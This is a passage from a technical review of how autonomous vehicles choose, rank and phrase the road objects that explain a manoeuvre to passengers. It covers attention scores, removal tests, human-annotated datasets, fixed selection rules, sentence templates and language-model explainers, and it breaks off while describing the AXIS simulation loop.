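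Risk is the harm an object could cause. Salience is how strongly it draws a person's or a network's attention. Influence is how much it changed the manoeuvre, and only influence makes an object significant to the decision. In the lane-change scene, the van coming up in the left lane is risky, and it is salient to a passenger who has seen it in the mirror, but vehicle 1 is the reason for the manoeuvre. A fire engine parked on the other side of the road with its lights flashing would be very salient, with little risk and no influence. Researchers use these words loosely. For example, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite work that defines "risk objects" by their influence, as those that make a human driver stop or change lane.

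### Attention inside a planner

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) introduced a planner that can score nearby vehicles by attention. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used its successor, PlanT 2.0, for their removal tests. PlanT receives each nearby vehicle as a box with a position, orientation, size and speed, and the route as a few more boxes. It is a transformer, a network that turns each item into a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes the lists in proportions set by attention weights. One extra item, which stands for no object, gathers information from all the others, and PlanT computes the trajectory from it. A vehicle's score is the total weight that this extra item gives it, summed over all layers and all the "heads" that do the mixing within each layer. Computing the plan takes about 11 milliseconds and also produces the score.

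To test the scores, Renz and colleagues took the rule-based driving program that PlanT learned to imitate and let it see only the vehicle with the highest score. The program should still drive well if that was the vehicle it needed to avoid. It kept 96.8% of its normal driving score when PlanT's attention chose the vehicle, but only 29.1% when it saw just the nearest one. Attention sometimes gave the highest score to the right vehicle even when it was behind two closer ones that were pulling away. In other scenes, the highest score went to a car close behind the ego vehicle instead of the relevant one.

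A removal score reached 82.8% on the same test, but it came from a different planner, PlanCNN, so the result doesn't show that attention is the better method. The test also measures risk, by checking whether the top-ranked vehicle is one that a careful driver has to avoid. PlanT could give most of its attention to such a vehicle and still base its trajectory on something else.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez directly compared PlanT 2.0's attention to each object with the effect of removing it. They ranked the objects by attention and cut the list at the first large drop in score. They calculated the scores from the last layer's weights alone, from the sum over all layers and heads, and by "rollout", which multiplies the layers' weights together to follow information through the network. The last layer did worst. Rollout made fewer false identifications than the sum but missed more relevant objects.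 The table gives the results for the sum.

| Road | Found, with one relevant object | Found, with two relevant objects | Correct, when attention selects one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, one lane each way | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes each way | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes each way | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

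The first two columns of results use a lenient cut-off and the last uses a strict one, so no single system could achieve the results in all the columns at once. When two objects are relevant, attention typically identifies one of them. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute this to a bias towards the object directly ahead, which PlanT 2.0 may have learned from its own expert, a program that sets its speed according to the vehicle in front. In one junction scene, a car ahead that is already leaving the junction gets the most attention and the score misses another car crossing the ego vehicle's path, so an explanation based on that score would tell the passenger about the wrong car.

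The last column may slightly understate how well attention performs. The removal test ignores small changes to the plan and overlooks redundant causes, so some of the "wrong" objects may have mattered. This does not explain the objects that attention missed. In the lane-change scene, attention would probably pick out vehicle 1, but it might do the same if vehicle 1 were pulling away and had no effect on the plan.

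### Why a large weight may have little effect

The argument about attention began with networks that classify text. In the simplest design, the network's decision depends on

θ · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …)

where hᵢ is the list of numbers for item i, αᵢ is its attention weight, and θ converts the mix into a decision. Item i therefore contributes αᵢ × (θ · hᵢ), and the attention weight is only the first factor. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the van has a weight of 0.6 and a second factor of 0.1, while vehicle 1 has 0.3 and 2.0. Vehicle 1 then contributes 0.60 and the van 0.06, although the van gets twice the attention.

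Another difficulty is that hᵢ may contain information about other items. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On film reviews, the correlation was about 0.37 for networks in which each word's numbers also reflect the words around it, and about 0.65 for networks that process each word separately. When they instead measured how much deleting each word changed the output, the correlation with attention was about 0.3 for the first kind of network. PlanT mixes information between objects at every layer, so after the first layer the numbers labelled "van" may partly describe vehicle 1.

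Jain and Wallace also argue that very different attention weights can lead to the same output. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but they found another set that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They object that Jain and Wallace altered the weights after training, separately from the parts of the network that compute them, so no actual model produced the alternatives. They also argue that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one. To test this, they trained complete networks to give similar predictions with different attention, then used each set of weights to guide a simpler model that sees one word at a time. On film reviews, the ordinary weights gave an F1 score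 of 0.905 and the alternatives 0.700, so the ordinary weights contained information about which words matter. There was practically no difference on one of the four datasets, medical records of anaemia.

This is a good answer to the argument from altered weights. But Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation experiments convincing, and those matter more to a passenger. Someone who asks why the car moved left wants to know whether it would have done so without vehicle 1, and deleting vehicle 1 tests this. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, take the middle position that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, unlike transformers. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's results are therefore better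 evidence about planners than either side's experiments with text.

### Attention that belongs to another network

An attention score can at best explain the network that produced it, which is not always the one that chose the manoeuvre. *XAI-Interpreter* (Ünal, Öksüz and colleagues, 2025) describes a module with two scores, neither of which comes from the car's planner.

The first is a heatmap over the camera image. Grad-CAM uses gradients to find the parts of the image that most affected a network's output, in this case an object detector's. If the heatmap highlights vehicle 1, it shows why the detector recognised a car there, but not whether that car influenced the lane change, because the detector doesn't choose manoeuvres.

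The second score runs from 0 to 1 and covers vehicles in the ego vehicle's lane and the lanes next to it. Ünal and colleagues give a PlanT model each vehicle's size, speed, heading and distance, along with points on the ego vehicle's trajectory, and take the scores from its attention. They then pass the scores to a separate planner. The scores may well affect that planner's decision, but measuring how much would require testing the planner itself. The score leaves out traffic lights and pedestrians, so it could not explain most stops in a town.

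Ünal and colleagues tested the module in simulation and report that the scores matched the values they expected, with nearby vehicles scoring higher than distant ones. This is weak support, because a score based only on distance would pass the same check, and distance did so badly in Renz and colleagues' test.

*DriveBLIP2* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to train a system to weigh objects. The system explains two-second clips from DRAMA, a dataset of 17,785 risky situations in Tokyo in which people have marked the significant object and labelled the car's reaction, such as stopping. An "attention map generator" detects the objects in a frame and gives each one a weight. It is trained to favour the objects that people marked and to predict the labelled reaction. A vision-language model then writes the explanation from a version of the frame that hides most of what surrounds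 the favoured objects.

The generator's weights are thus predictions of what an annotator would mark. The object with the highest weight was the marked one in 47.0% of cases, and the marked object was among the top three in 63.2%. The explanations still scored 2.15 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely a text matches human-written ones, almost the same as the 2.16 they scored when the system was given the marked object. Without any guidance they scored 1.54. Perhaps explanations score higher when their phrasing fits the template of object, action and position to which Ling and colleagues had reduced the human explanations. In one failure, the system reported a car parking in front of the ego vehicle when the marked object was a pedestrian crossing the road.

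### What people mark as important

Annotators can be asked a clear question about which objects matter. *Rank2Tell*, by Sachdeva, Agarwal and colleagues, asked them to imagine that they were driving and mark whatever the car should pay attention to in order to drive safely. The dataset has 116 clips of about 20 seconds, all at junctions, and five people labelled each one. They saw the view from three cameras, the car's speed, an arrow showing where it was going, and the previous four seconds of video, but not what happened next. They rated the importance of each object they marked as high, medium or low. They also recorded what it was, where it was, how it was moving and how the car responded to it, then combined these details in a sentence saying why it mattered.

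Sachdeva and colleagues report an agreement coefficient of 0.92, which counts as excellent. Much of that agreement is probably about objects that everyone considered unimportant. All five annotators agreed on 86% of the objects most often rated "not important", but on only 28% of those most often rated high and fewer than 1% of those most often rated low. In one scene, a pedestrian was crossing in front of a car that was about to turn right. Four people marked the pedestrian, and the fifth wrote that the pedestrian was unimportant.

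The way they combined the ratings also favours caution. If two of the five people marked an object, its final label came from those two alone, so an object that most annotators ignored could still count as important. This makes sense for a warning system, where a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm. In an explanation, it would add objects that most people would not mention.

Their own model chose the right importance level for 80.9% of objects, or 89.4% when it only had to separate important objects from unimportant ones. Unimportant objects are so common that they inflate the first figure. The model's F1 score was 92.6 out of 100 for unimportant objects, but 58.8 for high importance, 28.9 for medium and 20.5 for low. It would be risky to let such a model decide which of two cars to mention first.

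A person labelling the lane-change scene could reasonably rate the van high, even above vehicle 1, because it is approaching in the lane the ego vehicle is about to enter and a driver who forgot about it might cause a crash. The van does need watching, but a rating of high, medium or low doesn't show whether an object counts for or against the manoeuvre. A car that relied on the rating might therefore tell its passenger that it moved left because of the van, when the van was a reason not to. The van would also be missing from Rank2Tell's images until it had nearly drawn level, because the cameras cover only 134 degrees to the front.

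*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduces the BDD-OIA dataset, which partly solves the problem of the missing sign. It contains 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets, which online workers labelled with four actions (move forward, stop or slow down, turn or change lane to the left, and turn or change lane to the right) and 21 explanations. The action labels record everything the car could do, rather than what the driver did. The reasons for stopping include a traffic light and an obstacle. The explanations for lane changes are reasons the action is not possible, such as "obstacles on the left lane". That label would apply to the van if it were too close. However, no label covers moving left to get round a slow car, which is the actual reason for the manoeuvre.

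Xu and colleagues trained a network to choose objects and predict both actions and explanations. Learning the explanations raised its F1 score for actions from 0.675 to 0.734, and they conclude that explanations help the network find the objects that matter. The explanations scored only 0.422, but they scored almost as well when the network used randomly selected objects (0.413) or only features of the whole scene (0.419). The explanations evidently depend little on the chosen objects. On a crowded street, "Obstacle: car" may be a good guess whichever car the network selected.

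*AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) released a much larger dataset in September 2026, with 416,119 frames from Waymo recordings of rare and difficult situations. It gives 395,379 objects an "impact rank", where rank 1 means the strongest influence on the ego vehicle's driving. People with driving experience assigned the ranks by choosing and ordering up to five objects that they would prioritise in the same situation. Their instructions favoured traffic controls, nearby objects, moving objects, and anything likely to affect the space the vehicle would drive into. A second person checked each frame, and a third settled serious disagreements. The ranks therefore record what a trained annotator would prioritise, not what any planner relied on. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, wrote the accompanying reasons for simple scenes, and GPT-5.2 wrote them for more complicated ones.

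The dataset contains less ranking than its size suggests. Rank 1 accounts for 67.9% of the objects and rank 2 for 25.3%. If each frame has at most one object of each rank, about a third of the frames have no ranked object, and only 37% of the rest have a second one, so the "most important" object is often the only one ranked in its frame.

Bao and colleagues trained eight models with these annotations. The share of rank-1 objects found rose from 10% to 83% for Qwen3-VL, and from 66% to 82% for Alpamayo-1.5, a model built for driving. The displacement error between the predicted and recorded trajectories over five seconds also fell, by 7.84 metres on average, but most of this came from general-purpose models that had been very poor at driving. For Alpamayo-1.5, the error fell from 3.49 to 2.94 metres. When it was trained without the objects' image locations, the error fell only to 3.26 metres,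 so the locations account for more than half of the gain.

This suggests that human labels could become more faithful. A model that is given people's priorities as it learns to drive may come to rely on the same objects, and the labels would then describe its decisions too. But better trajectories on average do not show which object affected a particular trajectory. To test that, someone would still have to remove the rank-1 object and see whether the trajectory changed. Hand labelling is also expensive, and Lusvarghi and colleagues argue that scores computed from a planner scale much better because they do not need it.

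### Fixed rules

Rules avoid the cost of labelling. The developers of *ORION*, a driving VLA model, needed to choose objects automatically for millions of training questions and answers. They selected four groups:

- objects that might collide with the ego vehicle within three seconds
- the leading vehicles in its own lane and the adjacent lanes
- active traffic signals
- vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists

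These rules mostly describe risk. They are quick, give the same answer every time, and are easy to inspect. Vehicle 1 qualifies as the leading vehicle. The van is behind, so it can qualify only under the collision rule. If the ego vehicle moved left with the van 20 metres back, the van would qualify if it were closing at 8 m/s, with 2.5 seconds to collision, but not at 5 m/s, with four seconds, although the planner may have considered it in both cases. A pedestrian walking along the pavement would qualify whatever the van's speed. The rules also don't rank the objects they select, so that has to be done separately.

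*ORION* next gives the selected objects to a vision-language model, tells it that they are "most important" and asks it to explain why. The model also receives the ego vehicle's next action and has to give reasons for it. These instructions do not encourage it to say that a listed pedestrian made no difference. The resulting text may be plausible and well grounded, but the four rules determine which objects it discusses.

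Rules can be entirely faithful when the planner itself uses them. The expert program in Renz and colleagues' experiments identifies a single vehicle as its reason for braking, so a car driven by that program could tell the passenger which vehicle it was. Problems arise when we use one system's rules to explain another system's decision.

Scores that are quick to compute may be most useful for choosing the few objects that a slower method, such as exact Shapley values, then tests. Rules like *ORION*'s would seldom miss the car ahead or a pedestrian, and attention scores could add objects that no rule covers. For lane changes, the list would also need to include the nearest vehicle behind in the lane the ego vehicle is entering, or the slower method might never test that vehicle.

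## What the description contains and how it is ordered

After choosing which objects to mention, the system has to describe them so that the passenger can find them on the road and understand why they mattered. A full description says what an object is, what it is doing, where it is relative to the ego vehicle and how it affects the manoeuvre. For example, "The car ahead of us is slowing down, so I'm moving left" contains all four.

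Datasets of road scenes often include the type, action and position of each agent. *ROAD* (2021) defines a "road event" as an agent, what it is doing and where it is, from the point of view of the autonomous vehicle. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) uses the same scheme, with 12 types of agent, 30 actions and 16 locations. An agent can have more than one action or location label. For example, a pedestrian can be both on the left pavement and at a bus stop. As in Rank2Tell, the images show only the view to the front, so the van behind would have no label.

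These labels don't include how the object affects the manoeuvre. One of *ROAD-Waymo*'s examples is "Car is Moving in Vehicle lane", which could describe most of the cars on a busy road. From a list of such events, a passenger can learn what the traffic is doing but not why the ego vehicle reacted to it. XAVI describes what "vehicle 1" does and how that affects the ego vehicle, but not where vehicle 1 is, so a passenger who sees three cars can't tell which one is being described.

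### A driving instructor thinking aloud

For *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) asked a driving instructor to think aloud while driving a research vehicle around London, to find out how an expert describes the road. They analysed three hours of video, with 87 stops, 31 lane changes to the right and 29 to the left. The instructor usually said what he had observed and then what he planned to do, sometimes with the road rule that applied. Once the car was moving steadily, he made general remarks on subjects such as the road layout or people on the pavement.

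His observations gave the type, action and position of a road user, as in "Got a bus pulling up on the left hand side". When there was a lot to see, he chose what was most relevant. He usually explained how an observation affected his driving when he stated his plan. For example, when he noticed a vehicle on the left with its indicator on, he said he would leave space in case it moved out. He also commented on things he had decided not to do. He said that going round a bus would have left him behind a vehicle that was already there, so that vehicle was a reason for what he did instead.

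This is only one instructor, who was trained in this kind of commentary and spoke as he drove rather than answering a question afterwards. In a running commentary, putting the observation first tells the listener where to look, but a passenger who asks "why did you do that?" has already seen the manoeuvre and wants the reason. People may also describe the same event differently later. *NARRATE* (2026), a dataset of real driving in Australia, includes both explanations that drivers gave on the road and explanations they recalled afterwards while watching the video.

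Omeiza and colleagues then wrote a program that produces explanations in the instructor's style. It represents each video frame as a row in a table. The columns give the state of the traffic light, the ego vehicle's next planned action, and what is happening in its own lane, in the neighbouring lane going the same way and in the lane with oncoming traffic. If a lane contains several road users, the table includes only the one with the most influence on the ego vehicle, judged partly by size and distance. The program works as follows:

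1. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, predicts the ego vehicle's action from the row.
2. Tree SHAP, a method of calculating Shapley values for decision trees, scores each column's contribution to the prediction.
3. The program picks a representative tree from those that voted for the winning action and reads off the conditions that led to its vote.
4. It keeps the condition with the highest score and any others that score at least about half as much.
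5. It converts these conditions into English using a fixed list of phrases.

When a car has stopped behind another car at a red light, the program outputs "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops". It leaves out the car in front, as the instructor might have done.

The forest learned from annotated videos of human driving, so the scores explain its own predictions, not the driver's decisions. It predicted the right action in 75% of test frames. That figure may be slightly too high, because Omeiza and colleagues divided the frames at random, and some test frames may have come from the same manoeuvres as training frames. A wrong prediction leads to a wrong explanation. In one clip, the forest predicted that the car would drive straight on when it was changing lanes to the right, and the program gave the green light as the reason.

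Twenty people with UK driving licences rated the explanations for 12 four-second clips, three for each action. On average, 14 of them judged the explanation of a stop to be fully correct, but only 2.3 did so for a lane change to the right. Omeiza and colleagues blame this on the small number of lane changes in their data and the lack of static objects in the table. In one clip, the program gave "Ego's next goal is to move to the right lane" as the reason for a move to the left, which is a poor explanation. The car's lane ran into roadside buildings, so the car would soon have to move right, but the table had no column for buildings. The program's measure of uncertainty for this explanation was zero, meaning complete confidence.

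Lane changes are probably also harder to explain from a table like this. A braking vehicle ahead is a reason either to slow down or to change lane, and the choice depends on how far away everything is and how fast it is moving. The table contains no distances, although Omeiza and colleagues noticed that the instructor relied on them and suggested adding them in future.

The judges also rated counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the car to act differently. Explanations for moving forward were rated lowest. On average, 6.7 people judged them correct, compared with 13 for stopping. One of the explanations for moving forward was that, for the car to stop, a vehicle would have to have stopped in its lane. Perhaps the judges objected that a red light or a pedestrian would also make it stop. With only three clips per action, though, one odd example could change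 the result considerably.

### How people explain driving videos

*X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger collection of 16,392 explanations from BDD-X, a dataset of dashcam videos in which online workers described what the car did and why. The explanations average 13.8 words, including the description of the manoeuvre, which leaves room for about one object. In one, the car moves to the middle lane "because a car is slowing in the left lane". Eight words give the other car's type, action and position, and "because" gives its bearing on the manoeuvre.

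The study examines each explanation's situation, word choice and sentence structure. It first sorts the explanations into 32 situations, such as obeying a traffic signal, overtaking or responding to a pedestrian. The classifier, called RACE, asks two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, to reason step by step and choose a situation. If they disagree, RACE asks GPT-4o and uses its choice.

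Zadeh and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.45%, but only for explanations on which their two human annotators agreed. Accuracy was 79.88% when measured against the second annotator alone, and 60.22% for explanations that the annotators first labelled differently and then agreed on in a meeting. The explanation about the slowing car, which describes what many drivers would call overtaking, illustrates the difficulty. GPT-4o mini treated it as preparation for the car's route, while the other two models treated it as an adjustment to nearby traffic.

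Zadeh and colleagues looked for words that are unusually common in each situation. "Red", "green" and "stopped" are typical of traffic signals, and "crossing" and "crosswalk" of pedestrians. Explanations of lane changes to prepare for a turn or exit often use "left", "right", "lane" and "exit". People therefore tend to name the object that is the reason for a manoeuvre, but mention directions when the reason is the route.

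The sentence structures are also quite predictable:

- At junctions and when merging, people usually give a movement and a direction or place, often with a cause, as in "The car turns left at the intersection because the light is green".
- For speed limits, road signs and school zones, they use short sentences about stopping or being in some state.
- For overtaking and lane changes that prepare for a turn, they write longer sentences with several phrases, and sometimes an extra clause.
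- For obstacles and sudden hazards, they usually keep the reason very short.

Zadeh and colleagues conclude that a small set of templates could be enough for an explanation system, and would be easier to control and audit than free text. This seems right for a system that already has the planner's reasons and only needs to phrase them. But the workers wrote these explanations while watching videos of other people's driving, so the patterns reflect familiar phrasing and don't establish which kind of explanation helps a passenger most. The templates have slots for the car, its action, places, objects and causes, but none for an object that counted against the manoeuvre.

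### XAVI's grammar

XAVI builds its sentences around the alternative that the passenger asked about, using Gyevnar and colleagues' pattern: "If we had done [alternative], then [effects] would have happened, because [causes]". The pattern leaves out the actual manoeuvre, on the assumption that the passenger saw it.

XAVI produces this sentence with a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols with words or other symbols. One rule divides the sentence into the alternative, the effects and the causes. Another replaces a list of causes with its first cause, the word "and", and the rest of the list. Because this rule can apply to its own output, the grammar can express any number of causes. A final step replaces clumsy phrases with simpler ones, so "with higher time to goal" becomes "slower".

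The causes appear in the order of the divergence ranking described earlier. To order the effects, XAVI takes each component of the planner's reward, such as journey time or smoothness, and calculates

ΔR = E[R | actual plan] − E[R | alternative]

where E[R | …] is the component's average value in the simulations that followed that plan. The component with the largest difference comes first, whether the difference is positive or negative.

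For the lane change, the passenger asks why the car did not go straight on. Gyevnar and colleagues generated several answers with different numbers of causes and effects.

| Contents | XAVI's wording |
|---|---|
| One effect, one cause | "likely reached the goal slower", "because vehicle 1 probably changes right then exits right" |
| With a second cause | adds "and vehicle 2 exits right" |
| With a second effect | adds "and with more jerk" |
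| With a third effect | adds "and with less angular acceleration" |

The longer versions are more complete, but most passengers would get little from the additions. Jerk is how quickly the acceleration changes, and angular acceleration is how quickly the rate of turning changes. A passenger might appreciate hearing that the ride would have been less smooth, but not in these terms. The second cause is even less helpful, because the sentence doesn't show why vehicle 2 matters or that it matters less than vehicle 1. Gyevnar and colleagues think the shorter explanations already contain the most important cause, but they had not yet tested the sentences on passengers.

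XAVI's "because" can also be misleading, since the system ranks causes and effects separately before the grammar joins them. In a second test scenario, the ego vehicle turns right at a junction while vehicle 1 waits to turn left. If the passenger asks why the ego vehicle did not go straight, XAVI can answer that the ego vehicle would not have reached its goal because vehicle 1 likely turns left. But the goal is down the road to the right, so the ego vehicle would have missed it whatever vehicle 1 did. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that vehicle 1 affects the ego vehicle's motion but is not directly responsible for this outcome.

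XAVI chooses "likely" or "probably" according to how probable an event is, not how much it influenced the decision. In the worked example, a probability of 0.75 gives "likely" and 0.6 gives "probably". An improbable event can be the whole reason for a manoeuvre, as when the ego vehicle slows down because a child on the pavement has a 5% chance of running into the road. The van is almost certain to continue along its lane, but it has much less influence than vehicle 1. A passenger who hears that vehicle 1 "probably" turns off might also think that the reason for the manoeuvre is uncertain. In XAVI's sentences, significance affects only which causes appear and in what order.

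### Putting a score into words

The simplest way to express significance is to mention the most important object first. This needs only a ranking, so it would work with AnchorReasoning's impact ranks as well as with scores. But order is a weak signal, because "a car ahead and a cyclist" could also mean that both mattered equally, or that the vehicle detected them in that order.

Another way is to leave out objects that score below a threshold. Omeiza and colleagues set theirs relative to the top score, so if the highest score is 0.70, another object needs about 0.35 to be included. This keeps explanations short, but the program will name the top object even if its score is tiny. A fixed threshold avoids that problem, but it can exclude every object when many small influences add up.

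Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024), in *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, tested whether language models follow such rules. Their system explains why an image classifier gave a street scene a label such as "parking lot", rather than why a vehicle made a manoeuvre. It gives GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 a table that scores each kind of object from 0 to 10, and the model uses the table to answer a user's questions. Across 42 cases, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze checked whether the model gave the right number of causes, preferred those scoring above 5 and mentioned them in order.

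| Requirement fully met | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of causes | 24% | 76% |
| Choice of causes | 5% | 71% |
| Order of causes | 5% | 76% |

Both models are long out of date, and current ones would presumably do better. But a program that sorts a list and drops everything below 5 would score 100%, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step. Both models also rarely compared the label with an alternative unless the user asked, even though their instructions included an example of such a comparison.

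Words such as "mainly" and "partly" can show that one object mattered much more than another, but they have to match the scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) studied how language models turn signed Shapley values into short texts. Each text had to explain the four most important factors behind a prediction, such as whether a student would pass an exam. An automatic check of 100 texts by a DeepSeek model found mistakes in 31, mostly in the ranking. He and Martens had deliberately chosen this set, the worst of four, to leave room for improvement.

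In one text, the four factors were in the right order, but the least important began with "most critically". In another, the second factor "slightly" improved a football team's chances and the third gave a "minor" boost, so a reader could not tell which mattered more. A revised version called them the second and third most important factors, which is clear but would sound odd in a car.

Other mistakes reversed a factor's effect. According to one student's scores, a lack of family support made a pass more likely, but the model wrote that it made a pass less likely, the effect most people would expect. A language model could easily make the same mistake about driving and describe Gupta and colleagues' black truck, which had been a reason to keep going, as a reason to brake.

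He and Martens reduced the number of faulty texts from 30 to 3 by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each text against the scores and revise it twice. When they added a step that asked for smoother writing, at least 25 texts were still faulty after the revisions, partly because that step grouped similar factors and so changed their order. A fixed list of phrases avoids this risk. For example, a system could use "mainly" only when the top score is at least twice the next.

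The most exact option is to state how significant the object was. In the illustrative scene, the probability of changing left was 0.80, and it fell to 0.10 without vehicle 1. The car could therefore say, "Without the car ahead, I would almost certainly have stayed in my lane." Here a probability word does express significance, because it describes what the ego vehicle would have done without the object. Giving the numbers would be more precise but would probably make the sentence harder to follow.

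### Objects that counted against the manoeuvre

All these choices are harder when an object counted against the manoeuvre. Omeiza and colleagues' program keeps only conditions with high positive scores, so it would leave out the van however strongly the van counted against the lane change.

Tekkesinoglu and Kunze's scores hide such objects less obviously. They remove each kind of object from the image in turn and calculate

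importance = (p_max − p) / (p_max − p_min)

where p is the label's probability after the removal, and p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest probabilities after any removal. They then convert the result to a scale from 0 to 10. In their parking-lot example, the label starts with a probability of 52%. Removing the cars lowers it to 17%, so cars score 10. Removing the driveways raises it to 76%, so driveways score 0, although they were the strongest evidence against the label. Removing the traffic signs leaves the probability at 52%, which gives them a score of 4. An object with no effect therefore outranks one with a large opposing effect.

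Suppose that, in the lane-change scene, removing the parked car leaves the probability of moving left at 0.80, so its removal score is 0. Removing vehicle 1 lowers the probability to 0.10, and removing the van raises it to 0.95. On the 0–10 scale, the same formula would give vehicle 1 a score of 10, the parked car 2 and the van 0. An explanation that mentioned two objects would name vehicle 1 and the parked car, even though the parked car played no part in the decision.

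It is better to rank objects by the absolute value of their scores, which puts the van second, and to use the sign to choose the wording. "Because" introduces an object that counted for the manoeuvre, and "although" or "despite" introduces one that counted against it.

An opposing object is worth mentioning only if the passenger has probably noticed it or if it nearly changed the decision. Most passengers who ask why the car stopped at a red light don't need to hear that a lorry was behind it. The passenger might have noticed the van, but its score of −0.15 is too small to have nearly changed the decision.

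### Three sentences for the lane change

With scores of +0.70 for vehicle 1, −0.15 for the van and 0 for the parked car, the shortest useful explanation mentions one object: "I moved left because the car ahead was slowing down to turn right." It gives the main reason in 13 words, about the average length in BDD-X. It leaves out the van, so a passenger who saw it coming may wonder whether the ego vehicle detected it. It also presents the right turn as a fact, although the planner gave it a probability of only 0.75. "Was slowing down, probably to turn right" would be more accurate, because the ego vehicle could measure the slowing but had to predict the turn.

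A sentence with two objects could be "I moved left because the car ahead was slowing down, although a van was coming up behind in the left lane." It tells the passenger that the car treated the van as a reason against moving left. But it doesn't show that vehicle 1 mattered more than four times as much as the van, or that the ego vehicle would most probably have moved left with or without the van. It might even worry a passenger who had not noticed the van. Adding "far enough back" would help, but the score contains no distance, so the system would have to get the distance from the planner's record.

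Both sentences leave out the parked car, which is correct if it had no influence. But a score of 0 does not always justify leaving an object out. If either of two slow cars would have been enough to cause the manoeuvre, removing only one of them also gives a score of 0.

A contrastive sentence in XAVI's style would be "If I had stayed in the right lane, we would probably have arrived later, because the car ahead was slowing down to turn." This states the advantage of moving, which the other two leave the passenger to work out. The score of +0.70 shows that vehicle 1 changed the decision, but not whether the move was meant to save time or avoid a collision, so the advantage has to come from the planner's rewards. The sentence again omits the van because it covers only the disadvantages of staying, and the van was a disadvantage of moving left.

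This sentence also answers only one version of the question. If the passenger means "why didn't you let the van go first?", none of the three scores is enough. The van's score of −0.15 shows that the van made moving left less attractive, but not why moving ahead of it was better than waiting. To explain that, the system would have to compare the planner's rewards for changing lane before and after the van passed.

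## Language models that explain a finished plan

CEMA finds causes by comparing simulated worlds, then puts them into words with SimpleNLG rather than a language model. SimpleNLG takes the parts of a sentence, such as a subject and a verb, and arranges them grammatically. Gyevnar and colleagues preferred SimpleNLG to neural text generation because they lacked annotated data and because neural models sometimes invent content. They had also tried ChatGPT as a baseline, but its answers were very inconsistent and only sometimes correct.

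The drawback is that the answers are rather bare ("Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us") and somebody has to prepare for each question. In the CEMA experiments, the researchers translated every question by hand into a description of the manoeuvre it referred to. A passenger might ask something nobody prepared for, such as why the car didn't let the van go first. Language models can interpret such a question and phrase an answer, so researchers have kept trying to make them reliable enough.

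### Giving the model the plan

The model first needs the car's planned movements as input. Earlier captioning systems for driving used video and the car's current control signals, so they could describe only current or past actions. In *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Yamazaki, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a system from Nissan that uses the planned trajectory instead. They argue that the plan determines which objects deserve attention. For example, the camera image of a stopped vehicle ahead could be identical whether the car will stop behind it or go round it. The gap to that vehicle matters if the car will stop, while pedestrians and vehicles in the neighbouring lanes matter more if it will go round.

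Nissan's system draws the trajectory as a line from the camera's point of view, along with the lane lines and road edges. The line is red where the car will go fast and green where it will go slowly. A vision-language model based on BLIP-2 then describes the manoeuvre and gives a reason for it. Yamazaki and colleagues tested three ways of combining the drawing with the camera image, using two hours of driving in a Japanese city. All three did better than the camera image alone.

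With the line drawn directly over the camera image, the model scored 0.478 for manoeuvres and 0.277 for reasons on BLEU-4. This metric measures how closely the wording matches a human caption. Processing the two images separately and joining the results lowered the manoeuvre score to 0.417 but slightly raised the reason score to 0.290, perhaps because the line no longer covered vehicles and pedestrians. A version that used attention to link the two images scored highest on both, with 0.483 for manoeuvres and 0.340 for reasons.

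In one scene, the car was driving at a steady speed, but the model without the trajectory wrote that the car would stay parked because the vehicle in front had stopped. The attention version got both the manoeuvre and the reason right. In another scene, the car was slowing down because the vehicle in front had slowed, but the attention version wrote that both were accelerating. Yamazaki and colleagues attribute this error to the use of a single camera image, which cannot show how another vehicle's speed is changing. That does not explain the mistake about the car itself, since the colour of the line should have shown its planned speed.

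A trajectory also contains no reasons, so the reasons in Nissan's training data come from the people who annotated the video. Giving the model the plan can lead to a more suitable reason, but that reason is still a guess about what influenced the planner.

### Letting the model run its own tests

A language model can make better guesses if it can test them. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, connect one to a driving simulator. Their system, AXIS, works as follows:

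1. A program puts the scene into words. It lists each vehicle's positions and speeds and names its manoeuvres, with their start and end times.
2. The language model reads this description and the user's question, then chooses one query. "Remove" takes a vehicle out of the scene, and "add" puts in a new one with a starting point and a goal. "Whatif" makes a vehicle carry out a particular manoeuvre at a particular time. "What" looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given moment.
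3. The simulator runs the changed scene and returns the vehicles' movements and the ego vehicle's rewards, such as its time to the goal.
4. The program puts these results into words, and the model writes a provisional explanation.
5. The model chooses another query, for up to ten rounds, or stops early by answering "DONE". It then writes a final explanation from everything it has seen.

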